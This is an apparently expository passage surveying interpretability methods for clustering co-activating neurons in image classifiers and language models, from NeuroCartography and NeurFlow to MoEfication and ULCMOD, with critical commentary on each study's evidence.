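C and D score higher on raw count, Jaccard overlap and cosine similarity, while A and B score higher on correlation and z-score. Correlation and z-score are better for finding a specific relationship. The chance that A is active rises from 10% to 40% when B is active, but the chance that C is active rises only from 50% to 54% when D is active. C and D coincide so often mainly because each is active half the time. If the neurons in each pair were unrelated, the Jaccard overlap would still be about 0.33 for C and D, compared with 0.05 for A and B.

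Shilov and colleagues avoid raw counts because neurons that are often important for the model's prediction will often appear on the same prompts, even if their functions are unrelated. In a graph built from raw counts, such neurons would have strong links to almost every other neuron and would pull unrelated neurons into the same group. They therefore weight each link by a z-score that accounts for how often each of the two neurons appears.

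Correlation and the z-score agree in the example because, when neurons are either on or off, the hypergeometric z-score is exactly the correlation multiplied by √(N − 1). The two therefore rank all pairs in the same order on any given set of inputs. Unlike the correlation, the z-score grows with the dataset. With 10,000 inputs in the same proportions, the correlation between C and D is still 0.08, but their z-score rises from 2.5 to 8. A high z-score thus means that a relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but the relationship can still be very weak. Shilov and colleagues keep links with a z-score of at least 8, over ten million prompts. Under the hypergeometric formula, a pair could reach that score with a correlation of 0.0025.

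None of the four measures handles nested concepts well. Suppose a dog neuron is active on 100 of the 1,000 inputs and a dobermann neuron on ten of those 100. Their correlation is only 0.30 and their Jaccard overlap 0.10, even though the dobermann neuron is never active without the dog neuron. All four measures are also symmetric, so they can't show that one neuron's activity implies the other's but not the reverse. Groups built from them will tend to contain neurons that are about equally specific.

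### A hundred billion pairs

The 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. Storing one four-byte score for each pair takes around 420 gigabytes, and many clustering algorithms need the full table of scores.

The number of pairs also creates a statistical problem. A z-score of 2.5, like that of C and D, would occur by chance in somewhat more than one unrelated pair in 200, or about 600 million times among 105 billion unrelated pairs. With a threshold of 8, the usual approximation gives an expected total of less than one accidental link in the whole model.

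That approximation is inaccurate for rare neurons. If two neurons each appear on 100 of ten million prompts, the expected number of shared prompts is 0.001, and a single prompt shared by chance gives a z-score of about 32. Millions of pairs could pass the threshold this way. Shilov and colleagues also require a pair to appear together on at least five prompts, which removes these cases.

Several shortcuts make the number of comparisons manageable, but each loses some information. Comparing neurons only within their own layer leaves 3.3 billion pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, but it would miss the group that favours vowels after "an", which has one neuron in each of six layers. Top-k lists save more work. With five neurons from each of the 30 layers that Shilov and colleagues use, a prompt yields 150 neurons, so only 11,175 of some 92 billion possible pairs need counting. Pairs that never appear together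 take up no space. However, neurons just outside the top five count as inactive.

Park and colleagues use a form of hashing that puts neurons with similar responses into the same bucket with high probability, so only neurons in the same bucket need a close comparison. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons rather than its square, though some similar neurons will land in different buckets.

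Another shortcut is to cluster twice. Yu and colleagues compared their method with several standard clustering algorithms, some of which could not handle all the neurons in a language model at once. For those, they first used a fast algorithm, k-means, to merge the neurons into 10,000 small clusters, and then grouped the clusters' averages. That reduces the problem to about 50 million pairs of clusters. But if k-means puts two neurons together by mistake, the second algorithm can't separate them.

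Yu and colleagues also shorten the rows with principal component analysis before running these algorithms. Here the analysis combines inputs, and each row still belongs to one neuron, so the network can still be interpreted through its own neurons.

### When correlated neurons are duplicates

With fewer neurons, none of these shortcuts is necessary. NeuroX, a software toolkit for analysing neurons, computes the Pearson correlation of every pair over a set of tokens and converts it into a distance,

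dᵢⱼ = 1 − |rᵢⱼ|.

Each neuron starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, and stops when the smallest average distance exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. It can then pick one neuron at random from each cluster to produce a shorter list of "independent" neurons.

Because the code uses the absolute value of the correlation, two neurons with a correlation of −0.9 count as close. The documentation explains that neurons correlated in opposite directions may represent the same knowledge. This is reasonable for finding redundant neurons but odd for finding neurons that activate together, since negatively correlated neurons are high on different inputs. The choice matters less for neurons that are rarely active. Two neurons that are each active on a tenth of the inputs, and never together, have a correlation of only −0.11. The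 toolkit also has a second version of the function that uses signed correlations. The documentation says the two should give identical results, but they can disagree when correlations are strongly negative.

The clustering method comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to two language models, BERT and XLNet, using about 44,000 tokens of text. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of each token's vector, read at 13 points in the model, for a total of 9,984. These are coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, so the results apply to MLP neurons only by analogy.

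Dalvi and colleagues kept one random coordinate from each cluster and trained simple classifiers on the coordinates they kept, for tasks such as labelling parts of speech and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. With a distance threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's coordinates (leaving about 1,500) and 92% of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy.

The threshold is too loose to show that 85% of BERT's coordinates are copies of others. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, and a coordinate that has a correlation of 0.3 with another accounts for only 9% of its variance. More plausibly, the remaining 1,500 coordinates together still contain what the classifiers need. To tell whether the clustering is responsible for this, we would need to compare them with 1,500 coordinates drawn at random. The experiment also withheld coordinates only from new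 classifiers and left BERT itself intact, so it doesn't show that BERT could function without them.

At a stricter threshold of 0.3, where members of a cluster have correlations of roughly 0.7 or more, about 95% of clusters contained coordinates from a single layer or from neighbouring layers. Dalvi and colleagues take this as a reason to compress layers rather than remove them. Some of this clustering probably occurs because the residual stream is a running sum, so a coordinate's value after one layer is largely its value after the previous layer with something added. MLP neurons have no such link between layers, because each layer computes its activations afresh.

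Even among MLP neurons, a near-perfect correlation shows only that two neurons respond to the same inputs. If neuron 2's activation is always c times neuron 1's activation a₁, together they add a₁(v₁ + cv₂) to the residual stream, where v₁ and v₂ are their output vectors. A single neuron with output vector v₁ + cv₂ would have the same effect. One description can cover when both neurons are active, but v₁ and v₂ may promote quite different words, and removing either neuron would then change what the model does.

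Highly correlated neurons also do not necessarily represent a clear concept. Five copies of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would form an almost perfect cluster, but the cluster would not help a reader decide whether an image contained a cat or a car. Neurons for whiskers or headlights would help, but they correlate more weakly with the cat-and-car neuron because they are active on only some of the same inputs. A researcher who raises the correlation threshold to get tighter groups may therefore keep the duplicates and lose the neurons that would have made the meaning clear.

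## Grouping neurons in image classifiers

Researchers developed early methods for grouping neurons in image classifiers, where an activation map shows which part of a picture a neuron responds to and people can judge a group of neurons by looking at a few rows of images. At first, researchers grouped similar neurons by hand. *Summit* (2019) automated part of this work. For each class of image, it counted how often each neuron was among the most active, then linked neurons in different layers into a graph. But every node was a single neuron, so five neurons that all detected dog faces would appear as five separate nodes.

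The work up to 2024 is dated in that it studied convolutional networks designed in the 2010s, but its procedures still matter because newer methods rely on several of the same steps.

### The same images, then the same places

Park and colleagues built *NeuroCartography* in 2021 to merge such neurons automatically. They studied Inception v1 using ImageNet's 1.2 million images, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. They represented each neuron by the 200 images that produced the highest peaks in its activation map, and scored two neurons in the same layer by the Jaccard overlap of their lists. Two random lists of 200 images would share only 0.03 images on average, so even a small overlap is informative. Two neurons with 36 images in common have an overlap of 0.1.

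Park and colleagues use min-hashing to avoid comparing every pair of lists. Min-hashing gives each image in the collection a random number and describes each neuron by the lowest number on its list. Two neurons get the same description exactly when the lowest-numbered image across their two lists appears on both. Every image on at least one of the lists is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the probability of a match is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which is the Jaccard overlap.

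One match could easily be luck, so they repeat this with 6,000 different numberings and divide the results into 2,000 bands of three. If two neurons agree on all three values in a band, they land in the same bucket, and sharing one bucket in any band is enough to make them candidates for a group. This is locality-sensitive hashing. For two neurons with overlap s, the probability of becoming candidates is

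1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰.

The chance that two neurons share at least one bucket is about 2% for an overlap of 0.02, 22% for 0.05, 86% for 0.1 and nearly 100% for 0.2. A neuron's buckets depend only on its own list, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair.

This shortcut is hardly necessary for Inception v1. The network's widest layer has 1,024 neurons, or about half a million pairs, and a computer can compare that many short lists directly. Recording activations took most of the computing time, with two passes of about five hours each, while each of the other steps took less than an hour. The shortcut would save more time in a much larger network.

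Neurons that share images may detect different things. Cars and roads often appear in the same photograph, so car neurons and road neurons can become candidates for the same group. Park and colleagues separate them by comparing activation maps. For each set of candidates, they sample up to 100 images from the members' lists and mark the positions where each neuron's activation is above zero. They then hash these positions in the same way, with 20 bands of 15 values. On a single image, two neurons share a bucket less than 0.1% of the time if their marked areas overlap by 0.5, about 50% of the time at 0.8, and 99% at 0.9.

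This is strict for any one image, but two neurons are grouped if they share a bucket on just one of the sampled images. So a car neuron and a road neuron could be grouped because of a single photograph in which both are active almost everywhere.

In one layer of Inception v1, the method groups neurons 460 and 483, which both respond to dog faces. It separates neurons that detect curves at different angles, though a person might group them, because comparing their maps shows that they respond to different parts of the many images they share. Neurons in different layers can never share a group. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a later visualisation system, describes the concepts found in this way as layer-dependent.

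Park and colleagues acknowledge that if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, their method cannot split it and group each part with similar neurons.

### A map of related concepts

The clustering separates a dog's face from its tail, but a researcher may also want to know that the two go together. For this, Park and colleagues compute a neuron embedding, which gives every neuron a vector. For each image, they list the neurons that have it among their top 200, shuffle the list, and treat neighbours on the shuffled list as related pairs. For a related pair i and j, they also draw ten random neurons m and adjust the vectors to reduce

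−log σ(Vᵢ · Vⱼ) − Σₘ [log(1 − σ(Vᵢ · Vₘ)) + log(1 − σ(Vⱼ · Vₘ))],

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The first term pulls the vectors of related neurons together, and the sum pushes them away from those of the random neurons. A further step flattens the vectors into a two-dimensional map.

The embedding ignores where in an image a neuron responds and covers all layers at once. It gives distances between neurons but doesn't sort them into groups. Neurons for dog faces lie near neurons for furry bodies. A small set of neurons that respond to watermarks lies far from all the others, because watermarks can appear on a picture of anything and so don't tend to occur with particular objects.

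Park and colleagues see it as an advantage that the embedding places neurons a and c near each other when both are related to a third neuron, b. But if b responds to both cats and cars, the embedding can place cat neurons and car neurons closer together.

The system can also activate a group without an input image, by setting every position in its neurons' activation maps to 1 and computing the effect on later layers. Doing this to the dog-face group activated later groups for furry dog faces, and others that matter for breeds such as beagles. This shows what the connections can transmit when nothing else is active, which may differ from what happens with a real photograph.

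### What human judges saw

To test whether the groups made sense to people, Park and colleagues recruited 244 online workers and showed them image patches for six neurons at a time. In most sets, five neurons came from one group, formed either by NeuroCartography or by hand, and the sixth was drawn at random from the rest of the network. In the remaining sets, all six neurons were random. The workers, who knew that a set might contain no group, marked any neurons they thought belonged together.

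| Set shown | Random neurons wrongly included | Separation of members from intruders (AUC) | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six random neurons | 30.6% | – | – |
| NeuroCartography group | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Hand-picked group | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The AUC is the probability that more people include a randomly chosen member than a randomly chosen intruder, so 0.5 is chance. For the last column, an automatic language tool compared the short descriptions that different people wrote for the same set. Descriptions of different sets had an average similarity of 0.30.

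The automatic groups are clearly better than random ones and somewhat worse than hand-picked ones. However, the intruders were fairly easy to spot. A neuron drawn from anywhere in the network may detect edges or simple textures, and it would stand out among dog faces even if the group were badly formed. A harder test would use intruders from the same layer that respond to the same images in different places, because the comparison of maps has to exclude these neurons. The study also does not establish whether the network uses the groups. Park and colleagues suggest that future work measure how accuracy changes as neurons are removed.

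### Starting from one image

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, start with one image, find other images that the network processes in a similar way, and then look for a small set of neurons that these images have in common. They count each position in an activation map as a separate neuron, so one channel contains many neurons.

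Chang and colleagues record only whether each neuron is on (its activation is above zero) or off. This makes sense in a network that uses ReLU because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the later layers amount to a single linear formula as long as no neuron changes state. Two images that produce the same states go through the same formula. The distance between two images is the number of neurons that are on for one and off for the other.

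The selection then works as follows:

1. Take the target image and its nearest neighbours by this distance, usually five to ten images in all.
2. Keep only the neurons that are in the same state for all of these images.
3. For each remaining neuron i, compute dᵢ = |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the share of the neighbours for which it is on (either 0 or 1) and qᵢ is the same share among all other images.
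4. Select the neurons with the largest dᵢ, usually nine to fifteen of them.

Chang and colleagues define a relaxed decision region as the set of images that produce the same states in the selected neurons, and they treat these images as sharing the concept. They aim to select neurons whose states the neighbours match but other images do not. The number of mismatches is a sum over neurons, so each neuron contributes its own dᵢ independently of the others, and selecting the neurons with the largest dᵢ gives the best possible set.

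The formula defines a group by a shared pattern of states, some of which can be "off", so the neurons need not be active together. A neuron that is on for all the neighbours and for 3% of other images scores 0.97, but one that is off for all the neighbours and on for 90% of other images scores 0.90 and may also be selected. The formula also has no penalty for duplicates. If all the selected neurons had identical states on every image, the group would distinguish the neighbours from other images no better than one of those neurons alone.

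One region in the twelfth layer of the VGG19 network contained images from several of the classes the network had learned. They showed dogs of several breeds and a gymnast's parallel bars. The maps of the selected neurons highlighted legs.

Chang and colleagues measured whether the regions in networks trained only to tell cats from dogs also grouped images by breed. For each of 50 target images, they calculated the share of images in its region that showed the same breed as the target. The photographs cover 37 breeds, so about 3% of a random set would match.

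| How the images were chosen | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest by ordinary (Euclidean) distance between activations | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Nearest by number of differing on/off states | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Same states in the selected neurons | 35% | 41% | 35% |

Most of the improvement comes from using on/off states. Selecting neurons adds two to eight percentage points, and a dozen or so neurons identify the breed at least as well as the full set. Even so, about 60% of the images in a typical region are of some other breed. The comparison does not include an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much the selection rule contributes.

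Chang and colleagues also use the regions to explain mistakes. One network labelled a French bulldog as a Saluki, a long-legged hound. They compared the image's neighbours with other French bulldogs, and the neurons that distinguished the two groups were associated with long legs. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on activations alone. The leg neurons may be active during the mistake without causing it. Switching them off and checking whether the label changes would test this directly.

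### NeurFlow's chains of groups

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use interventions of this kind in *NeurFlow*. They study ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), and build a separate graph for each class, working backwards from the output. For the class "bee", they take images that the network labels as bees and cut them into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes. They define a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate it most.

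They then ask which neurons in the preceding layer matter most to this concept. Removing some of those neurons changes the target neuron's activations, so different patches may enter its top 50. The core concept neurons are the set, of at most 16 neurons by default, whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches in place:

L = (original patches still in the top 50) / 50.

If only ten of the original patches remain, L is 0.2. Finding the best set would mean trying every combination, and a layer of 1,024 neurons has more than 10³⁴ combinations of 16. Cao and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation x, they increase the activation from zero to x in N = 50 steps, measure at each step how sensitive the target neuron is to it, and compute

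T = x × (average sensitivity over the steps),

summed over the target's 50 patches and all positions. They keep the 16 neurons with the largest scores of either sign, and repeat the process for each of these, layer by layer. So although the definition of a core neuron refers to removal, the method chooses the neurons by gradients.

To handle neurons that have several meanings, Cao and colleagues next cluster each neuron's 50 patches into "semantic groups", which for the cat-and-car neuron might be cats and cars. Then they cluster the semantic groups of all the core neurons by the average activations each group produces. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if a semantic group from each falls into the same cluster. A neuron can therefore belong to several neuron groups, which was impossible in NeuroCartography.

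Finally, they weight the links between layers. For each semantic group of a target neuron, they divide each core neuron's T by the sum of all the core neurons' absolute T values. If three neurons have T values of 6, 3 and −1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The link between two neuron groups is the sum of the weights between their members. Positive and negative weights can cancel, so a link can be weak even when individual neurons have considerable influence.

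| Step | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Finding a neuron's top patches | Activations |
| Choosing core neurons | Gradients, as an estimate of what removal would do |
| Forming semantic groups and neuron groups | Activations |
| Weighting links between groups | Gradients |
| Testing the core neurons and some of the groups | Removal of neurons |

Cao and colleagues believe they are the first to use neuron groups as the basic units for explaining how a network works. NeuroCartography had already drawn graphs of neuron groups linked across layers, but it did not split mixed neurons or test the groups by removing them.

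Using only images from one class can also make the groups look cleaner. If a neuron responds to bees and to something that never appears with bees, the graph for "bee" will not show its response to the other thing. Using one class is reasonable for explaining why the network classifies an image as a bee, but the label given to the neuron may not hold for other images.

### How faithful the NeurFlow graphs are

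Cao and colleagues first tested whether gradients find the right neurons. For 50 target neurons per layer, removing the core neurons changed the top patches more than removing random sets of the same size, with few exceptions. When they removed neurons one at a time, the correlation between the gradient score and the resulting L was above 0.6 in every layer, but it was lower when they removed larger sets.

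Random sets are a weak baseline because most of a layer's neurons have little to do with any particular target. An older method that picks the neurons with the largest connecting weights is a better baseline. On average, NeurFlow's choice lowered L by 0.082 more than this method's in ResNet50 and 0.013 more in GoogLeNet. Out of 50 patches, that is a difference of about four in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet.

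They also measured the effect on classification for 50 classes. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. The results were less stable with four or eight core neurons per target, and the loss of accuracy was negligible with 20 or 24. Enlarging the default sets by half made almost no difference in ResNet50 but improved performance by 25% in one GoogLeNet layer, so 16 neurons per target are not always enough.

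These results are good evidence that the core neurons matter, but they provide little evidence about the groups, because accuracy would fall by the same amount if the same neurons had been divided into different groups or not divided at all.

Cao and colleagues tested the groups on images that ResNet50 wrongly labels as bees. Earlier work using image captions had suggested that the network associates bees with flower petals. In a late layer, NeurFlow found one group for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees. To measure whether a group responds to an image patch, they divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean. If four neurons are at 0.8 and a fifth is at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.64 but the geometric mean is only 0.33. The score is high only when all the neurons respond, so a group can resolve the ambiguity of a mixed neuron. They use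 only the five most typical members because a single outlier can distort the score.

Many of the wrongly labelled images scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. When Cao and colleagues removed the neurons in either of these groups, the network stopped predicting "bee", while removing random neurons changed almost nothing. The images whose bee score fell most when they removed each group contained petals or greenery. This second result is more convincing, because removing any influential neurons might change a prediction but would not necessarily affect petal images most. When Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment for bald eagles and great white sharks, removing the main groups again changed the predictions. The groups' own patches also generally resembled the images whose scores fell most, though the researchers judged this by eye. A stronger test would be to shuffle the core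 neurons between the groups and check whether the match with petals disappears.

Researchers have also begun to study models other than convolutional networks. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the neurons that contribute most to a vision transformer's predictions, and finds that the model uses similar neurons for similar classes. *NeuronEye* (2026) forms clusters by concept in a model that handles both images and text, but it clusters sparse units learned from the model's activations, not the model's own neurons.

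### Checking a group by eye

People can check a group of image neurons quickly and cheaply. Workers in the NeuroCartography study needed no training and took about 40 seconds per set, and the whole experiment cost a few hundred dollars. A similar check for language neurons would require people to read many passages and work out what they have in common.

The ease of the check is also a weakness, because people readily see patterns that are not there. Even when a pattern is real, they may disagree about what it is. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed people the images for single units of a sparse autoencoder. For one unit, an AI model and several participants wrote that it detected tree branches. Others mentioned the colours of the branches and background, and one thought it might concern the habitat or size of the bird in the picture. All these readings fit the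 images, but pictures of branches without birds, and of birds without branches, would help decide between them.

The choice of patches can also make a group look more consistent than it is. Park and colleagues use 200 images per neuron, about one in 6,000 of the collection, so these images could leave out many other things that the neuron responds to more weakly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own use of top patches. For some neurons, even the top patches have no consistent pattern. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) shows one example and adds a step to verify each proposed concept.

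The problem remains with automatic labelling. Cao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe what the patches in each group have in common, and their instructions allowed it to ignore outliers. Ignoring outliers produces a clear label when one or two patches are in the group by accident, but it can hide a second meaning that appears in only a few patches.

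## Dividing all the neurons of a language model into groups

Grouping neurons in language models began largely as a way to save computation. An MLP layer computes every neuron's activation for every token, although in a ReLU model most of these activations are zero. The model could skip the inactive neurons if it could predict which they were with little computation. Predicting each neuron separately would take about as much computation as calculating its activation, so engineers look for blocks of neurons that tend to be active together and make one prediction per block. Interpretability researchers want similar blocks for a different reason and have adopted the engineers' methods, which put every MLP neuron in exactly one group.

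### Splitting a layer so that only parts of it run

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with T5, a family of language models that use ReLU. In a version of T5-Large trained further on specific tasks, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. They divided each MLP layer into groups of 32 neurons, so each 4,096-neuron layer of T5-Large had 128 groups. They treated each group as an expert in a mixture-of-experts model and added a small router to choose which groups to run for each token. The neurons keep their original weights, and running all the groups gives exactly the original output.

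They tried two ways of forming the groups. One clusters the neurons' input weight vectors wⱼ, without using any activations. It does this with balanced k-means, a version of k-means that makes all clusters the same size. Two neurons with similar input weights have similar dot products with any token vector h, so they should usually be active together.

The other way measures co-activation directly. For each pair of neurons in a layer, Zhang and colleagues compute

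cᵢⱼ = Σₛ aᵢₛaⱼₛ,

summed over the inputs s on which both neurons are active. These values are the links of a graph, and a partitioning algorithm cuts the graph into equal groups while trying to cut as little link weight as possible. The algorithm first merges strongly linked neurons to make the graph smaller. It cuts the small graph in half, cuts the halves in half, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 groups. Finally it undoes the merging and swaps individual neurons between groups wherever this reduces the weight of the cut links.

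Like a raw count, the sum cᵢⱼ tends to be larger for neurons that activate often, so two neurons can end up in the same group merely because both are often active. This does little harm when the goal is to save computation, since the router can run the groups of frequently active neurons nearly all the time and skip the others. But it is a drawback for interpreting what a group represents.

Zhang and colleagues tested T5-Small on a sentiment task, using only a fifth of its groups for each input. The router chose some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. Inputs that used the same rarely chosen group resembled one another much more than they resembled the inputs of other groups. This difference was small for the groups chosen most often. The rarely chosen groups are therefore more likely to have a subject that can be described, though Zhang and colleagues did not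 try to label them.

Across the models they tested, running 10–30% of the MLP parameters preserved over 95% of the original performance. Their comparison with random groups suggests that this does not show the layers consist of functional parts. The table gives the accuracy of T5-Large on two tasks when it runs a fifth of its groups. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE is a reading comprehension exam. The "ideal" router picks the groups with the largest total activation. It has to compute the whole layer first, so it saves no computation, but it shows how well a given set of groups could do.

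| How the groups were formed | MNLI, ideal router | MNLI, trained router | RACE, ideal router | RACE, trained router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.3% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| By input weights | 88.8% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| By co-activation | 89.1% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Original model, all neurons | 89.5% | 89.5% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

With an ideal router, random groups lose only about two points on MNLI and one on RACE, so good performance with a fifth of the neurons is mainly evidence that activity is sparse. On average, about 2.5% of the neurons are active on an input, or roughly 100 in each layer. If they were scattered at random over 128 groups, they would fall in about 71 of them, and the router could still run the 26 groups with the strongest activations.

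The columns for the trained router give better evidence that the groups are real. There, grouping by co-activation beats random grouping by 3.4 points on MNLI and 4.0 on RACE. A router can more easily predict whether a group will be active if its neurons tend to activate together. Clustering by weights does almost exactly as well as clustering by co-activation, which suggests that much of the co-activation in these layers comes from neurons that respond to similar directions of h.

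### Neurons that are nearly always active

Few activations in gated models are exactly zero, so engineers had to adapt the procedure. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters neurons by their gate weights instead of their input weights. In *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) recorded which neurons of Llama-2-7B had the largest activations, in absolute value, on each token. Most neurons were in this set for roughly 7% of tokens, but some were in it for nearly all of them. A method that treats all neurons alike may scatter these constantly active neurons over many groups, and the router then has to run most of the groups for every token.

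Pei and colleagues therefore put the most frequently active neurons in a shared group that always runs, and cluster the rest by their patterns of on and off states. This also helps interpretation, because a neuron that is active on everything has no particular subject and would make any group it joined harder to label. However, they record activations on just eight passages of 2,048 tokens and count only ten neurons per layer as active on each token, so an average neuron in Llama-2-7B counts as active about 15 times. That may be enough to build a faster model, but it is little evidence of what a neuron does.

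In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of neuron by how much their activity varies between tasks. They compute a neuron's average absolute activation on each task, then divide the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. In Qwen2.5-7B, most neurons in the first and last layers have a low ratio, meaning they are about equally active on every task. Many neurons in the middle layers have a high ratio.

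Zhao and colleagues also compared tasks by the activity of their specialised neurons and found that related tasks had similar activity. They conclude that neurons form natural clusters organised by task, but the comparison is not enough to show this because it measures similarity between tasks, not between neurons. Two translation tasks could activate almost the same neurons even if most of those neurons were also active on other tasks.

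Whether a layer can be treated as a set of experts depends on its inputs as well as its weights. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) found that sparse mixtures of experts can closely approximate the MLP layers of ordinary language models, but not when the inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution.

### Testing whether the groups specialise

Zhengyan Zhang, the first author of *MoEfication*, later led a team that studied whether groups formed in this way have distinct functions (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*). They used the *MoEfication* method to divide each layer of T5's encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, into 16 groups. For comparison, they studied Switch Transformer, a similar model that was built with 16 experts in every second layer before training.

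The researchers prepared 576 yes-or-no tests. In 529 of them, the task is to tell which of two senses a word has in a sentence. In another 39, it is to tell whether a statement about a given kind of fact is correct. The last eight come from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment. For every neuron and test, the researchers took the neuron's highest activation in each text and measured how well this number separates the "yes" texts from the "no" texts. They counted the best 1% of neurons in each layer as specialised for that test.

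If the groups had nothing to do with function, specialised neurons would be spread over them at random. Zhang and colleagues called a group a functional expert if it contained so many specialised neurons of one kind that this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The results for T5 were:

| Network and groups | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
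| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained network pass the threshold for specialising in word senses, although only one in a thousand should pass by chance. That expected rate is calculated as if the tests were independent, but a neuron that does well on one pair of word senses tends to do well on others, so a random group with a few such neurons easily gets a high count. The random groups are therefore a fairer baseline than the nominal threshold. Compared with them, the MoEfication groups are only modestly specialised for word senses, but much more specialised for facts and language tasks.

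Some of this specialisation follows from how the groups were made. Neurons that are active on the same texts will be about equally good at separating "yes" texts from "no" texts on any test. Clustering an untrained network in the same way would show how much specialisation arises like this, but Zhang and colleagues tried only random groups in their untrained network. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) clusters randomly initialised models alongside trained ones as this kind of control.

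The objection applies less to Switch Transformer, because its neurons were not sorted by similarity. Its experts were functional in 35%, 26% and 22% of cases for the three kinds of test, compared with 23%, 5% and 0.3% for random groups. But its router sends different tokens to different experts throughout training, which makes them more likely to specialise. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary models, which have no router.

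Zhang and colleagues also intervened on T5, this time with 96 groups per layer, which they ranked by their neurons' scores on four language tasks. Adding random noise to the activations of the top 10% of groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to chance level. When they added noise to more than 6% of the neurons in those layers, choosing whole groups lowered accuracy more than choosing the same number of neurons by their individual scores. They infer that the neurons in a group work together.

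This is stronger evidence than the counts, but it has two gaps. The experiment compared the groups only with neurons chosen individually. Comparing them with whole groups picked at random would show whether disturbing any set of similar neurons is unusually harmful. The noise also hurt five tasks that weren't used in the ranking, so these groups may matter for language tasks in general. Nobody checked whether disturbing them also impaired the model's knowledge of facts or word senses.

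Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch and saved copies along the way. The ranking of groups by their scores on each test had largely settled after about 15% of training, whereas the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain this difference, because random groups also settled more slowly than the real ones. The researchers conclude that training first establishes a coarse division of labour and then refines the neurons within it. For T5, they took the groups from the finished model, so the experiment would miss any T5 groups that formed early and later dissolved.

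### Grouping neurons and texts at the same time

Yu and colleagues jointly divide the neurons and the input texts into groups, rather than testing for functions chosen in advance. Their method, ULCMOD, covers all layers at once, so a group can include neurons from any layer. It starts from the z-scored activation matrix described earlier, which has one column per text.

The aim is to find K modules. Module k consists of neurons Uₖ and texts Sₖ, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. If the rows and columns of the matrix are ordered by module, the modules form K blocks along the diagonal. A good division has high activations inside these blocks. The first part of the score, ξ, is the average activation over all neuron–text pairs that share a module.

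Maximising ξ alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones, so Yu and colleagues multiply it by a balance score:

L = ξ × B, with B = K / Σₖ [1 / (|Uₖ| × |Sₖ|)].

The product |Uₖ| × |Sₖ| is the size of module k's block, and B is the harmonic mean of the block sizes. If two modules divide four neurons and four texts evenly, each block has size 2 × 2 = 4 and B is 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4.0. If one module instead has three neurons and three texts and the other has one of each, the block sizes are 9 and 1 and B is 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. The harmonic mean favours the even division because a single very small block lowers it sharply, whereas an ordinary average would favour the uneven division, 5 to 4.

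There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm, called IterD, improves a starting division step by step:

1. Start from a rough division, such as one made by k-means.
2. Take each neuron in turn, calculate what L would be with the neuron in each of the K modules, and move it to the best one at once.
3. Do the same for each text, keeping the neurons where they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round moves nothing.

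Suppose two of the four neurons have activation 1 on texts 1 and 2 and −1 on texts 3 and 4, and the other two have the opposite activations. The texts are divided correctly, but one of the first two neurons is in the wrong module. The blocks then have sizes 2 and 6, so B is 3. The average activation inside the blocks, ξ, is 0.5, so L is 1.5. Moving the neuron to the correct module raises ξ to 1 and both B and L to 4.

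If a neuron is active only on texts 1 and 3, it fits both modules equally well, so the balance score alone decides and the algorithm puts the neuron in the smaller module. The method assigns every neuron to a module, even those that don't belong in any, such as the constantly active ones that Pei and colleagues set aside.

No move lowers L, so the process must stop, but it may stop at a division that is far from the best one even though no single move improves it. A different starting point or order of neurons could give different modules. Yu and colleagues do not report how much the modules vary between runs.

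### How the modules compare with ordinary clusters

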